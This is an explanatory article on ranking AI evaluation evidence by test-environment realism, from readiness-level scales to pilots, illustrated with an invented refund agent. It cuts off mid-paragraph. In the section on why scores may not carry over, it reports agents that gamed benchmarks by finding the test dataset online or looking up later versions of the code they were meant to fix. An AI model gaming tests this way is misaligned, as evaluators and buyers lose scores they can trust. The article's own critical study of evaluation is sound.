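# Grading evidence of AI competence by how realistic the test environment is

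## What is being graded, and why the test setting matters

Grading evidence by test environment is a way to judge how well test results support a claim that an AI system can do a particular job. The assessor first looks at where each result came from. Made-up test questions rank low, simulations rank higher, and a record of good work under real conditions ranks highest. NASA began ranking spacecraft technology roughly this way in the 1970s, and several research groups have since adapted its scale to AI.

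The method addresses a practical problem with benchmark scores, which companies quote when they release a model and officials rely on in procurement guidelines and policy papers. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that these scores are a poor guide to how a system performs once people use it. They cite a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system.

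### The claim and the target setting

A competence claim is a statement that a named AI system can do a named task, to a stated standard, in a stated setting. "This model is good at customer service" does not qualify because it gives no standard or setting, so no test result could refute it. The target setting is the real conditions in which the system is claimed to work, including its data, tools, users and stakes. Environment fidelity is how closely the test conditions match that setting.

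In an invented example, a retailer is considering an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can look things up and take actions through software tools. The supplier claims that the agent correctly settles at least 95% of all the retailer's refund requests. There are three test results.

| Test | Result | Difference from the target setting |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark, 500 tasks | 92% correct | General tasks, with no link to this retailer |
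| Simulated copy of the retailer's system, 3,000 requests | 2,880 correct (96%) | No live customers and no real money |
| Pilot with live customers, 60 requests | 57 correct (95%) | Low-value requests only, with staff checking the agent |

One result is below the claimed standard, one is above it, and one meets it exactly. The retailer can't tell from the percentages alone which to believe. The pilot looks most like the real job, but it is by far the smallest test and left out every expensive refund, while the claim covers all refunds.

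### The usual settings

A synthetic test probes one property using inputs the tester invents, such as a dozen emails that each ask for a refund after the deadline. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

In a simulation, the test environment responds to what the AI system does. A second program may play the customer, and a mock database may change when the agent issues a refund. A copy of a real system reproduces the actual software, rules and often the records of the target setting, but actions in it have no real consequences. The two categories overlap, and the refund agent's second test has features of both.

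A supervised pilot lets the system work on live cases while people watch and can step in. A pilot planned as a test with a limited scope is a field trial. In monitored use, the system does its ordinary work and the operator records outcomes and failures. Even this setting yields usable evidence only if somebody prepared for it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main case, argues that some questions may become impossible to answer after deployment if the builders did not design the data collection for evaluation.

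An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. These studies can take place in a laboratory or a workplace, so they vary in how realistic their test environments are.

### Why a score may not carry over

Test conditions tend to be tidier than working conditions. A benchmark task usually contains a complete request with one problem in it, whereas a real customer may forget the order number, attach the wrong photograph and complain about a second parcel in the same message. The instructions in a test are also clearer, because each task needs a right answer. A program checks that answer, and it can check only what its author thought to specify. No one in a test loses money, grows angry or tries to cheat the retailer.

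AI systems are especially vulnerable to such differences. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) point out in *RAIL* that these systems depend on data, behave partly at random and react to changes in their inputs, so one that passed in the laboratory may degrade unpredictably in use.

The resulting error can make scores too high or too low. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did during tests, and compared their findings with reports from several evaluation organisations. Some scores were too high because web-browsing agents had found the benchmark's own dataset online, and coding agents had looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Other scores were too low. In some evaluations, faulty tool use accounted for more than half of the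 failed tasks, and a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Kirgis and colleagues' own case study, which resembles the refund example, concerns τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark in which a program plays the customer. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the benchmark understated what the agents could do by nearly 50% on a measure of repeated success. In the same logs, however, they found failures that the scores had hidden and that they expect would be catastrophic in deployment. They also cite earlier work in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which a pass rate counts the same as a refund that is a cent short.

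### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If the refund benchmark checked only the sum paid out, an agent could score well while paying the wrong customer. Internal validity is whether a study's design supports its conclusion about the cases studied. If staff in the pilot corrected some of the agent's mistakes before anyone counted them, the 57 successes would reflect the staff's work as well as the agent's. External validity is whether a result holds under other conditions, for instance whether success on low-value refunds extends to high-value ones.

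None of these properties guarantees another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this explicit for experiments in which only some participants receive AI assistance. A sound design can show that access to the AI caused a difference without showing whether the same would happen with other people, tasks, organisations or versions of the system. A realistic test environment helps mainly with external validity. It does little for a pilot with a bad scoring rule, which is one reason researchers dispute whether realism should come first in a ranking.

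Writers draw the boundaries between types of validity in different places. Kirgis and colleagues treat whether a score reflects capability as a matter of internal validity, which includes much that others would call construct validity. They also concede that the boundary can move depending on what a benchmark is meant to measure. A tight limit on how much text an agent may process threatens internal validity if the benchmark is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, but it is a problem of external validity if the benchmark is meant to measure the agent under exactly that limit.

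There is a deeper disagreement about what can be valid. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes one account, in which validity is a property of the measuring instrument. On the other account, it is a property of how someone interprets a score. The second account suits competence claims better, since the refund agent's 92% may be good evidence that it beats a rival on common tasks but poor evidence that it can run this retailer's refund desk. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise assesses the particular claim, and holds that stronger claims need more evidence. It also reports earlier work that found weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks.

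*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the testing of agents into task generation, user simulation and judgment by a language model, and concludes that validity failures in these layers compound. If each layer were 90% valid and independent of the others, the test as a whole would be about 73% valid. The paper presents its own figures as arithmetic on assumed inputs, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure it in any actual benchmark.

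### Levels as an ordinal scale

An evidence ladder ranks evidence in levels according to the environment in which it was produced. The level numbers form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the size of the steps between them. Evidence at level 6 is therefore not twice as strong as evidence at level 3, and the average of a level 3 and a level 7 has no clear meaning.

Once the levels have numbers, it is easy to forget that they only give an order. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* (2023) correctly calls NASA's scale ordinal, but then adds a level 0 for the stage of ideas and suggests that this gives the scale "a ratio level of measurement quality". A ratio scale, such as length, needs equal steps as well as a zero, and adding a level 0 does not make the steps equal.

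### Where ranking by environment came from

Stan Sadin of NASA devised the technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974. *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports that the first publication outside the agency came in 1989 and had seven levels. The levels were a response to a recurring disagreement between researchers, who thought a technology was ready, and mission planners, who did not. The top three levels in the 1989 version already depended on the test environment, ranging from tests in simulated or real space conditions to validation of a whole system in space.

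*Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) set out the nine-level version that most organisations now follow. The notes to *From NASA to Startups*, Lab to Market Leadership's interview with Mankins, date his addition of levels 8 and 9 to the late 1980s. Levels 1 to 3 run from basic principles to a proof of concept. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at levels 5 and 6 the technology works in a "relevant environment". Level 7 requires a prototype in space, level 8 a finished and flight-qualified system, and level 9 successful missions. For example, a new solar-cell material reaches level 5 in a vacuum chamber with simulated sunlight. A radiator that uses droplets of liquid has to fly on a Space Shuttle or a space station to reach level 6, because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works. Mankins's examples for level 9 include a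 new AI tool in mission control.

Mankins's definition of level 7 uses the phrase "space environment". The European Union's version uses the broader phrase "operational environment", which suits a scale now used outside the space programme. The US Department of Defense, for example, has required readiness levels in new procurement programmes since 2001.

NASA's current systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, define all three environments. A laboratory environment does not address any of the conditions in which the product is meant to operate. The operational environment is the one in which the final product will run. A relevant environment is the part of the operational environment that a test must include to show the critical risks. For software, the rules define the operational environment by the "operational platform". This is too narrow for a refund agent, because the same program on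 the same servers has a different job when the customers or the sums change. The target setting of a competence claim therefore has to include the customers and the sums.

Medicine's evidence hierarchies, by contrast, rank evidence by study design. In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination put randomised controlled trials at the top, comparisons without randomisation below them and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Such rankings mainly reflect internal validity, or how well a study guards against bias, so a trial can rank high even if its carefully selected patients differ from those in an ordinary clinic. Later systems, most notably GRADE, let assessors mark a trial down for this mismatch, which they call indirectness.

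Drug regulation moves from pre-clinical tests to trials to surveillance after approval. Weidinger and colleagues illustrate what surveillance can add with a US database of adverse events, which helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

### Maturity and strength of evidence

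NASA built its levels to describe how far a technology has come in development, not how strongly the evidence supports a claim about what it can do. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, explains in its *TRA Guide* that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level to a project or judge whether the project can meet its performance goals.

The best evidence for readiness levels also concerns project management. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while the others ran 20 months late on average and their development costs grew by 32%. This supports using the levels in planning, but it does not establish that a level-7 system does its job correctly 95% of the time.

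The difference between the two ideas is clearest when a finished product moves to a new place. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* instructs assessors to drop a flight-proven system to level 5, at least at first, if its architecture and environment have changed. Likewise, the refund agent could be a mature product with years of service at other shops, and the retailer would still have little evidence of how it performs with the retailer's own customers and rules.

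Maturity scales can still serve as evidence scales, partly because both take the test environment into account. Vasquez and colleagues offer the Unified AIRL, their nine-level AI scale, to investors, project managers and policy bodies as a measure of maturity, but it ranks systems mainly by the environment that produced the evidence that they work. Any gaps in a maturity scale's validation carry over when it is used to grade evidence. *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* finds no indication that anyone established the validity and reliability of NASA's original scale, and *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, reports that nobody has shown that its levels predict outcomes.

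Mankins's scale also leaves out failed tests. It requires a successful demonstration for level 6, so a technology's level depends on the most demanding test it has passed. Someone assessing evidence has to count disappointing results too, such as the refund agent's benchmark score three points below the standard its supplier claims.

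## The published scales and how they differ

Most published scales for grading AI evidence adapt NASA's readiness levels, but they grade different things. Some grade a whole technology, such as machine translation. Others grade a single project, a method of checking for bias, or the argument that AI increases a particular danger. The same simulation can therefore rank near the bottom of one scale and in the middle of another.

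### The European Commission's levels

AI Watch, the European Commission's service for monitoring the development and use of AI, published its first report on readiness levels in November 2020 (*AI Watch*, 2020). Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, updated the ratings and covered more technologies. They wrote partly for researchers and companies that must state in funding proposals which level they expect to reach, and for the officials who assess those proposals.

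The scale follows the version of NASA's nine levels that the EU uses for research funding. Levels 1 to 4 are set in the laboratory, 5 and 6 in a relevant environment, and 7 to 9 in the operational environment. A relevant environment has conditions that are close to the real ones or simulate them. Level 5 requires components to work there, and level 6 requires a representative prototype to do so.

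The checklist accompanying the levels follows this order less strictly. At level 7 it accepts a demonstration in an "actual or simulated operational environment", and at level 8 it lists a demonstration of all functions in a simulated one. So near the top of the scale, a system's level doesn't always show how much contact it has had with real users.

### Readiness against generality

A technology such as machine translation has no single readiness level, because giving the gist of a web page is a very different achievement from translating novels well. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore draw readiness-versus-generality charts. The horizontal axis runs from narrow versions of a technology to general ones, and the vertical axis shows the nine readiness levels.

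Each chart orders the versions so that each one covers everything the previous one covers and more. For each version, it shows the highest readiness level that any research team or company has reached. It uses the best result rather than the average because AI developers copy each other quickly. Error bars show where the evidence is unclear or experts disagree.

Robot vacuum cleaners show why the horizontal axis matters. A machine that only vacuums floors has reached level 9 and is in many homes. One that also picks up objects, puts them back and works around people and pets would be at a much lower level, though people might call both cleaning robots.

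For machine translation, the chart has five versions.

| Version | Readiness level |
|---|---|
| A person translates with a computer's help | 9 |
| A computer translates with a person's help | 9 |
| Fully automatic translation of low quality | 9 |
| Fully automatic translation of high quality, restricted subjects | 1–3 |
| Fully automatic translation of high quality, any subject | 1 |

The authors took the steep drop after the third row as a sign that high-quality translation still needed basic research. They rated the best systems of about 2020, so the chart illustrates the method but is a poor guide to today's translation software.

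It also shows how hard the horizontal axis is to construct. The first three versions differ in how much work the person does, the third and fourth mainly in quality, and only the last two purely in range of subjects. The authors acknowledge the mismatch but keep the categories because translation researchers already used them. Both axes are ordinal, so points on the line between two versions have no meaning. The steepness of a curve also depends partly on how finely someone divides the axis, since splitting one version into several can make an abrupt change look gradual.

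For the refund agent, the axis might run from low-value refunds to all refunds and then to any customer complaint. The retailer's pilot would support a high readiness level only for low-value refunds.

The authors first estimated the ratings from research papers and product information, and a panel of specialists then reviewed them using the checklist. The panel was only partly independent, because most of its members worked at the Commission or the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did most of the authors, and one member was also an author. The authors would have liked a larger group with more training and a formal method of reaching consensus. Even that would have tested only whether experts agree on a technology's level, not whether technologies at level 7 go on to work better than those at level 5.

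### Levels for development teams

An AI Watch rating describes the best that anyone has achieved with a technology. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, instead grade the work of a particular team. They object that developers test models on a few curated datasets, in isolation from the products that will contain them. They consider NASA's full procedure excessive for machine learning and propose a lighter one, MLTRL, with levels from 0 to 9. A project must pass a review to move up a level.

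Level 0 is theory. At level 1, researchers run small experiments on sample data, which may be synthetic. At level 2, they use testbeds, which can be public benchmarks or simulations that closely match real conditions. At level 3, they bring the code up to prototype quality. At level 4, they try the technology on real, representative data from a possible application. At level 5, the technology becomes part of a larger process, and responsibility starts to pass from researchers to a product team. Level 6 is mostly the software engineering needed for a product with real users. Vasquez and colleagues match levels 6 and 7 to a pilot, level 8 to a complete and qualified system, and level 9 to sustained operation with monitoring.

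The reviewers change as the project advances. A PhD supervisor may be the only reviewer at level 0, but engineers join at level 3, and in many organisations product managers first see the work at level 4. A project can return to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A system with several parts takes the level of its least mature part.

Only some of these steps bring stronger evidence. The paper describes the data at level 3 as mostly the same as at level 2, and the data at level 5 as mostly the same as at level 4. A team can therefore move from level 2 to 3 by rewriting its code, or from 4 to 5 by involving more of its organisation, while its evidence about performance barely changes. This makes sense for managing a project, but a purchaser who saw only the number might think a higher level always meant stronger evidence.

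Lavin and colleagues call their approach proven and illustrate it with projects in medical diagnostics, consumer computer vision, satellite imagery and particle physics. These examples can show that teams can follow the process, but testing whether it makes systems more reliable would require comparing these projects with similar ones that didn't use it.

### Two scales with the name AIRL

In 2024, Browne, Pike and Bailey proposed an AI Readiness Level (AIRL) for national security. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the three interviewed defence experts who thought ordinary readiness levels worked badly for AI. A system advances on their scale only if it meets minimum standards in five areas: alignment (roughly, whether the system does what its users intend), justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness.

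In the case studies, commercially mature systems at readiness level 9 scored as low as AIRL 1, so the two scales can disagree sharply. To find out which gives the better warning, researchers would need to follow the systems into military service and record how they performed.

The Unified AIRL, which Vasquez and colleagues published in August 2026, combines AI Watch's levels, MLTRL and a 2019 model by Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer that rates matters such as data quality and legality separately. Vasquez and colleagues considered ranking work by reported performance but chose the test environment. A reader can usually find the environment in a written description, it means much the same in different fields, and it relates to the risk that remains before a result becomes a dependable product.

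The nine levels correspond one to one with the EU's readiness levels. The examples in the last column are for the invented refund agent.

| Level | Defining evidence | MLTRL level | What it could look like for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, with no experiment | 0 | A paper on how a language model might apply refund rules |
| 2 | A concept and exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 | Trials on a few dozen invented emails |
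| 3 | Proof of principle on a benchmark or in a testbed, with defined measures | 2 | A score on a public customer-service benchmark, compared with other systems |
| 4 | Components that work together in a controlled environment | 3 | The model, order database and payment tool connected in a test system |
| 5 | Validation on real, representative data in a relevant environment | 4 | Past requests from the retailer, with a count of money wrongly paid |
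| 6 | A demonstration within a larger workflow, to people outside the research team | 5 | The agent working inside the returns process, with written product requirements |
| 7 | A prototype in the operational environment | 6–7 | A pilot with live customers, or a trial in which the agent proposes decisions on live requests and staff make them |
| 8 | A complete system, verified against all requirements and certified where the field is regulated | 8 | The finished agent after it has passed every acceptance test |
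| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 | Everyday service, with checks for falling accuracy and a process for correcting it |

The environment is the main criterion but not the only one. A system in everyday use without monitoring stays at level 8, and a known defect, such as doubtful legal rights to the data, can keep it lower still. The scale was tried on ten graduate theses without expert ratings for comparison, so the paper makes no claim about its accuracy.

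In their review of earlier work, Vasquez and colleagues mention a third scale called AIRL, which measures how far companies have adopted AI. An advertised "AIRL 7" therefore means very little unless the supplier says whose scale it used.

### Scales for evidence of harm

Two other scales start from the harm an AI system might do. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, want to help developers, researchers and regulators check systems for bias, by which they mean a distortion relative to a chosen standard. They compare the field with medicine before it had standard hierarchies of evidence, and propose separate hierarchies for internal and external validity.

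The internal levels run from simple performance and fairness measures (I1), through checks across the whole design process (I2) and formal analysis of the system's logic (I3), to a combined assessment of performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty (I4). The external levels are closer to a ranking of evidence by strength.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Simulated or synthetic tests | Stress tests, experiments in an isolated environment |
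| E2 | Benchmarks | Public test sets and leaderboards |
| E3 | Tests in a realistic context | Pilots in a particular field, trials with users |
| E4 | Tests that link results to the system's inner workings | Audits of how a model reaches its decisions |
| E5 | Continuous monitoring of real operation | Incident reports, records of changing performance |

E4 does not fit the ordering by environment. Maghool and Ceravolo's ladder combines realism, transparency and duration, each of which they say strengthens external evidence. An auditor who examined the refund agent's model in a laboratory could therefore claim a higher level than the retailer could for a pilot with live customers. Knowing how the model works may help the auditor predict where it will fail, but it doesn't make the test more like the target setting.

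The authors describe the two hierarchies as "a first attempt". They built them from existing literature and worked through 30 examples of bias. These steps can show whether the framework can accommodate familiar problems. Testing whether E4 evidence predicts behaviour in use better than E3 evidence would require data from deployed systems.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* deals with a single danger, that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. It ranks the evidence in four tiers:

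1. **Theoretical arguments.** These include reasoning about the obstacles that past attackers faced, interviews with experts and forecasting exercises.
2. **Evals.** These are tests of a model's abilities that run on a computer. They range from multiple-choice exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment.
3. **Real-world uplift studies.** Participants attempt laboratory work with or without access to AI.
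4. **Actual incidents and near misses.** These would be the strongest evidence of all, and SecureBio hopes never to have any.

Demonstrations, such as a transcript of one alarming conversation, have no tier of their own. The post treats them mainly as a way to present other evidence.

The ranking is an opinion backed by argument, and nobody could yet have tested it thoroughly. SecureBio considers only one uplift study so far large enough, a randomised trial by Active Site. Researchers therefore have little evidence to check how well tier 2 results predict tier 3 results. Tier 4 evidence could also leave doubt, because investigators would need to show that the attacker would have failed without AI. The inquiries into the 2001 anthrax letters and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo took years even without that complication.

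### Where the orderings conflict

The table shows where each scale puts the same kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | AI Watch | Unified AIRL | E-levels | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument without experiments | 1–2 | 1 | No level | Tier 1 |
| Simulation | 5–6 if it closely matches real conditions | Usually 3 | E1 | Tier 2 |
| Benchmark | 5–8, depending on the benchmark | Usually 3 | E2 | Tier 2 |
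| Pilot in the real setting | 7 | 7 | E3 | No tier of its own |
| Study with a control group | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | E1–E2 | Tier 3 if it involves real laboratory work |
| Monitored everyday use | 9 | 9 | E5 | Tier 4, but only for incidents and near misses |

The level assigned to benchmarks varies the most. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that some fit level 5 or 6, depending on whether they test components or a complete system. Benchmarks for self-driving cars could count as operational tests at level 7, and some public competitions that use real cases could support level 8. They left a full mapping for later work and saw a danger in it, because a face-recognition system that scores 70% might make most of its errors on one kind of input, such as noisy pictures. They therefore thought the required score should be much higher, for example 99%.

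The Unified AIRL borrows its nine levels from AI Watch but puts public benchmarks at level 3. AI Watch's researchers wanted to know how far whole technologies had come, and benchmarks are one of the few sources of numbers that cover many technologies. Vasquez and colleagues want to know how far a particular project is from being a product. A team with only a benchmark score still has to connect its components and test them on real data from the intended use.

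That also explains why the Unified AIRL puts benchmarks and simulations at the same level. Neither has to involve the real data that level 5 requires, and this gap matters more to an investor than any difference between the two. SecureBio also groups them together, but because its readers doubt that good answers on a screen lead to success in a laboratory. The important boundary is therefore between tests on a computer and people doing the laboratory work. SecureBio concedes that evidence within tier 2 varies greatly. A task in which a model redesigns an actual pathogen's genome is more convincing than a multiple-choice test on college virology.

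Maghool and Ceravolo put simulations below benchmarks because simulated conditions are artificial and vary too little, whereas benchmarks allow comparisons between systems. Such comparisons help people who check many models for bias. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, gives every model the same pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and records which sentence the model scores as more likely. But a test that makes systems easy to compare isn't necessarily realistic. In the refund example, the E-levels would place the 500 general benchmark tasks above the 3,000 requests in a copy of the retailer's own system, although the order should be reversed for this claim.

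The scales also treat controlled experiments very differently. *The Gold in Bias* rates studies with a control group as high as I4, the top level for internal validity, but only E1 to E2 for external validity, on the grounds that they take place in an experimental environment. SecureBio puts randomised uplift studies just below actual incidents.

The scales disagree partly because Maghool and Ceravolo use two ladders, so they can rate a study high for its design on one and low for its artificial setting on the other, while SecureBio has to express both in a single tier. SecureBio also asks whether AI makes an attack easier. To answer that, researchers need to know how well similar people do without AI, and neither benchmark scores nor logs of what users did provide that comparison. The studies in tier 3 have the further advantage of including real laboratory work.

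Still, the low external rating is too sweeping. The retailer could randomly assign live refund requests to the agent or to its staff and compare the outcomes. This study would have a control group and take place in the target setting, so a rating of E1 or E2 would badly understate its realism. A high tier can also mislead. SecureBio notes that a study of novices may not persuade someone who worries mainly about people with some laboratory experience.

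Two kinds of research could help settle these conflicts. Several assessors could grade the same evidence independently to see whether they agree, as Vasquez and colleagues plan to do for the Unified AIRL with a larger collection of documents and expert ratings. Researchers could also check which kinds of test best predict results in more realistic settings. SecureBio proposes a version of this for biology, looking for benchmark results that rise and fall with the results of uplift studies. It calls these "correlates of uplift", after the immune markers that scientists use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. If simulations predicted results in realistic settings better than benchmarks did in some field, E1 and E2 would be in the wrong order for that field.

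### Choosing a scale

The Unified AIRL suits a purchaser best. Its levels distinguish a public benchmark (3) from tests on the buyer's own kind of data (5), a live pilot (7) and sustained service (9), which are roughly the stages at which a retailer could decide to stop or continue. The purchaser should apply the levels to its own setting and, following AI Watch's charts, ask what range of requests each result covers. AI Watch's ratings are of little use here. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave simple customer-service chatbots level 9, but that rating reflects the most mature products on the market and is not evidence about one supplier's agent. A company that builds its own system can use MLTRL to organise the work if it records the test results separately from the level. For a military buyer, the defence AIRL adds minimum standards that a good commercial record would not satisfy.

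A safety evaluator should choose a scale according to the harm in question. SecureBio's tiers fit claims about what people could do with an AI system's help, although an evaluator who mostly runs computer tests will need finer grades within tier 2. A reader's comment on the post describes a possible addition between tiers 2 and 3, in which experts would work through a realistic scenario with or without a model and write a laboratory protocol for an experienced practitioner to check. For bias, Maghool and Ceravolo's paired hierarchies are more useful because they separate the quality of a study's design from the realism of its setting. The evaluator should not rely on how they order simulations and benchmarks, and should rate a controlled experiment's realism by where it took place.

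A policy analyst comparing many technologies will get the most from AI Watch's charts, which make it harder to mistake success in a narrow task for general ability. The ratings need regular updating. An analyst who requires a certain readiness level should also require a level of generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that funding calls that demand high readiness can tempt researchers to solve a simplified problem in a carefully chosen domain, and that the solution may not work elsewhere.

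## Stating the claim and describing the test environment

After choosing a scale, the assessor writes down the claim and a description of the test. If either is vague, two people can assign the same result different levels without noticing that they are judging different things.

### Wording a claim that can fail

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which is abstract. Its main warning is that companies test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about broad abilities. Its example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions whose scores are often used to support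 inflated claims about reasoning.

A purchaser can usually avoid this problem by making a narrower claim. "The agent understands our customers" is a claim about a construct. The purchaser could instead claim that the agent settles a certain share of refund requests correctly. That share is a criterion, if someone has defined "correctly".

The supplier's claim about the refund agent has a number in it, but it still leaves the supplier room to explain away a bad result. A stricter wording would be:

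> Version 4.2 of the agent, with the model, instructions and tools listed in the contract, correctly settles at least 95% of all refund requests from the retailer's customers, without staff approval. A settlement is correct if the right customer receives the amount that the retailer's written policy sets.

The version matters because one product name can cover several different systems. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. It tells them to record the model version, the company that runs the model, the exact test code and all relevant settings. Two companies may run the same model with different limits on text length or at different numerical precision, which can materially change its abilities. Testers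 also often refine prompts to get a model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. The resulting score supports the refund claim only if the retailer will use the same prompts.

An agent can also meet a standard while making the errors that matter most. For example, one that mishandled only the most expensive 5% of refunds would meet the 95% standard. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), by Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. The retailer might include payments to the wrong person. Where no absolute standard is obvious, the institute suggests comparing the system with human staff, an earlier version or a similar system.

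The agent's degree of autonomy affects how to calculate its success rate. If the agent passes a fifth of requests to staff and correctly settles 95% of the rest, it has correctly settled only 76% of all requests by itself. The supplier could advertise either figure, so anyone stating the claim has to specify whether a referral counts as a failure. If staff approve every payment, the claim is about the agent and the staff together.

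The target setting is often the hardest part to write down, because the people who buy a system may not know how the work gets done. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) propose that evaluators begin with a "context brief", built from workshops, interviews and maps of the work process, to capture unwritten knowledge as well as official rules. The retailer's refund staff, for example, may routinely let loyal customers return items a few days late. An agent that followed the written policy would refuse those returns, so the retailer needs to decide before the test whether a refusal is correct.

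### Comparing the test with the target

A test environment has several parts, and each can be realistic or artificial independently of the others. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which developers train and test agents, defines an environment mathematically by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, a rule for how actions change the state, what the agent observes, and a reward. Usually the agent can't see the full state. A refund agent may see a message and a tracking record, but not whether the returned box is empty. A simulation could offer the right actions but get their effects wrong, perhaps by letting every payment succeed immediately.

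This definition doesn't cover where the tasks came from or what consequences an error has outside the test. A purchaser needs to know both, so the comparison below includes them among its seven features. All details of the pilot are invented, and some are new.

| Feature | Target setting | Pilot | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task selection | All refund requests | 60 requests, all for small sums | Poor |
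| Input data | Customers' own messages and photographs, the retailer's order records | The same | Close for cheap goods, unknown for expensive ones |
| Tools and permissions | The agent looks up orders and pays refunds | It looks up orders, but staff release the payments | Partial |
| Other people involved | Customers, including some who cheat | Live customers, plus staff who check each decision | Close for customers, poor for staff |
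| Length of the work | From one message to a dispute lasting weeks | Nearly all requests closed in a day | Poor |
| Consequences of error | Large losses, lost customers | Small losses, and staff may catch the mistake first | Poor |
| How success is judged | Correct under the policy, including after later complaints | Staff mark each decision on the same day | Partial |

The pilot has realistic data and customers, but most of the features that determine how much a mistake costs are artificial. The simulated copy of the retailer's system is nearly the opposite. Its 3,000 requests can include expensive goods and long disputes, but a program plays the customers and no money changes hands. Neither test is more realistic than the other in every respect. Adding more live customers with cheap orders wouldn't make up for the pilot's lack of expensive refunds. A separate set of rules is used to assign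 a level based on this kind of description.

Official guidance helps somewhat with the individual features. The International Network recommends that tests of a customer-facing product approximate real use in prompt format, interaction style and task complexity. It leaves most questions about agents to other guides, but considers its practices relevant to many agent tests. Singapore AISI goes further for complete systems, advising evaluators to access the system the way users do, keep its filters on, reproduce any memory of earlier conversations and make the replies from its tools faithful to the real ones. It also advises isolating the test from live systems, which limits how faithful those replies can be.

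A self-contained copy cannot reproduce some features of a real site. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of artificial websites for agents that use a browser, adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays because real sites have them. It cannot faithfully reproduce information that changes by the second, several people working on one document, or server records that persist and receive simultaneous changes. The last of these could matter to the retailer, because a customer may get two refunds if an employee and the agent both open the same order. A copy that handles one request at a time would never show this error.

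An artificial environment isn't necessarily easier than a real one. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) tested two agents on 25 tasks on imitations of Quora and GitHub. Both did worse there than on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live sites. The sample was small and the tasks differed from WebVoyager's, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far the scores would differ in general. But it is a reason not to give every artificial test less weight by a fixed amount.

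### Attempts to measure realism

Most descriptions of a test as "realistic" rest on its designers' judgment. Li and colleagues find well-established methods for checking whether an agent environment works correctly, but far less research on evaluating its diversity, complexity or fidelity. Existing attempts to evaluate these qualities measure quite different things.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, scores tasks for messiness. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers rated their software and research tasks on 16 factors meant to capture systematic differences between the test tasks and hard real-world work. The factors include whether the task is novel and whether resources are limited. Others, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, are whether mistakes are irreversible and whether success is difficult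 to measure.

AI systems did much worse on the messier tasks. *Against the METR graph*, a critical commentary from Transformer, says that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. The figure describes models available in early 2025 and is not a limit on current ones. The commentary also says that systems were improving at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks.

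METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are neat, meaning self-contained and well specified, to make them fair to both the agents and the humans who attempt them. A messiness score also measures tasks against hard real-world work in general, whereas fidelity depends on the particular work being targeted. Most refund requests are short and routine, so a test made up entirely of novel disputes with irreversible consequences would be messier than the retailer's real work and less faithful to it.

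Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, used ratings to check changes they made to existing tests. They studied agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Each task has an instruction *I*, an environment *E* and a grader *G* that decides whether the agent succeeded. The researchers kept *I* and *G* the same but replaced *E* with a modified environment *E′*, in which something a successful agent had relied on was no longer true. In one case, they changed the text encoding of the log files without warning the agent, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" found nothing.

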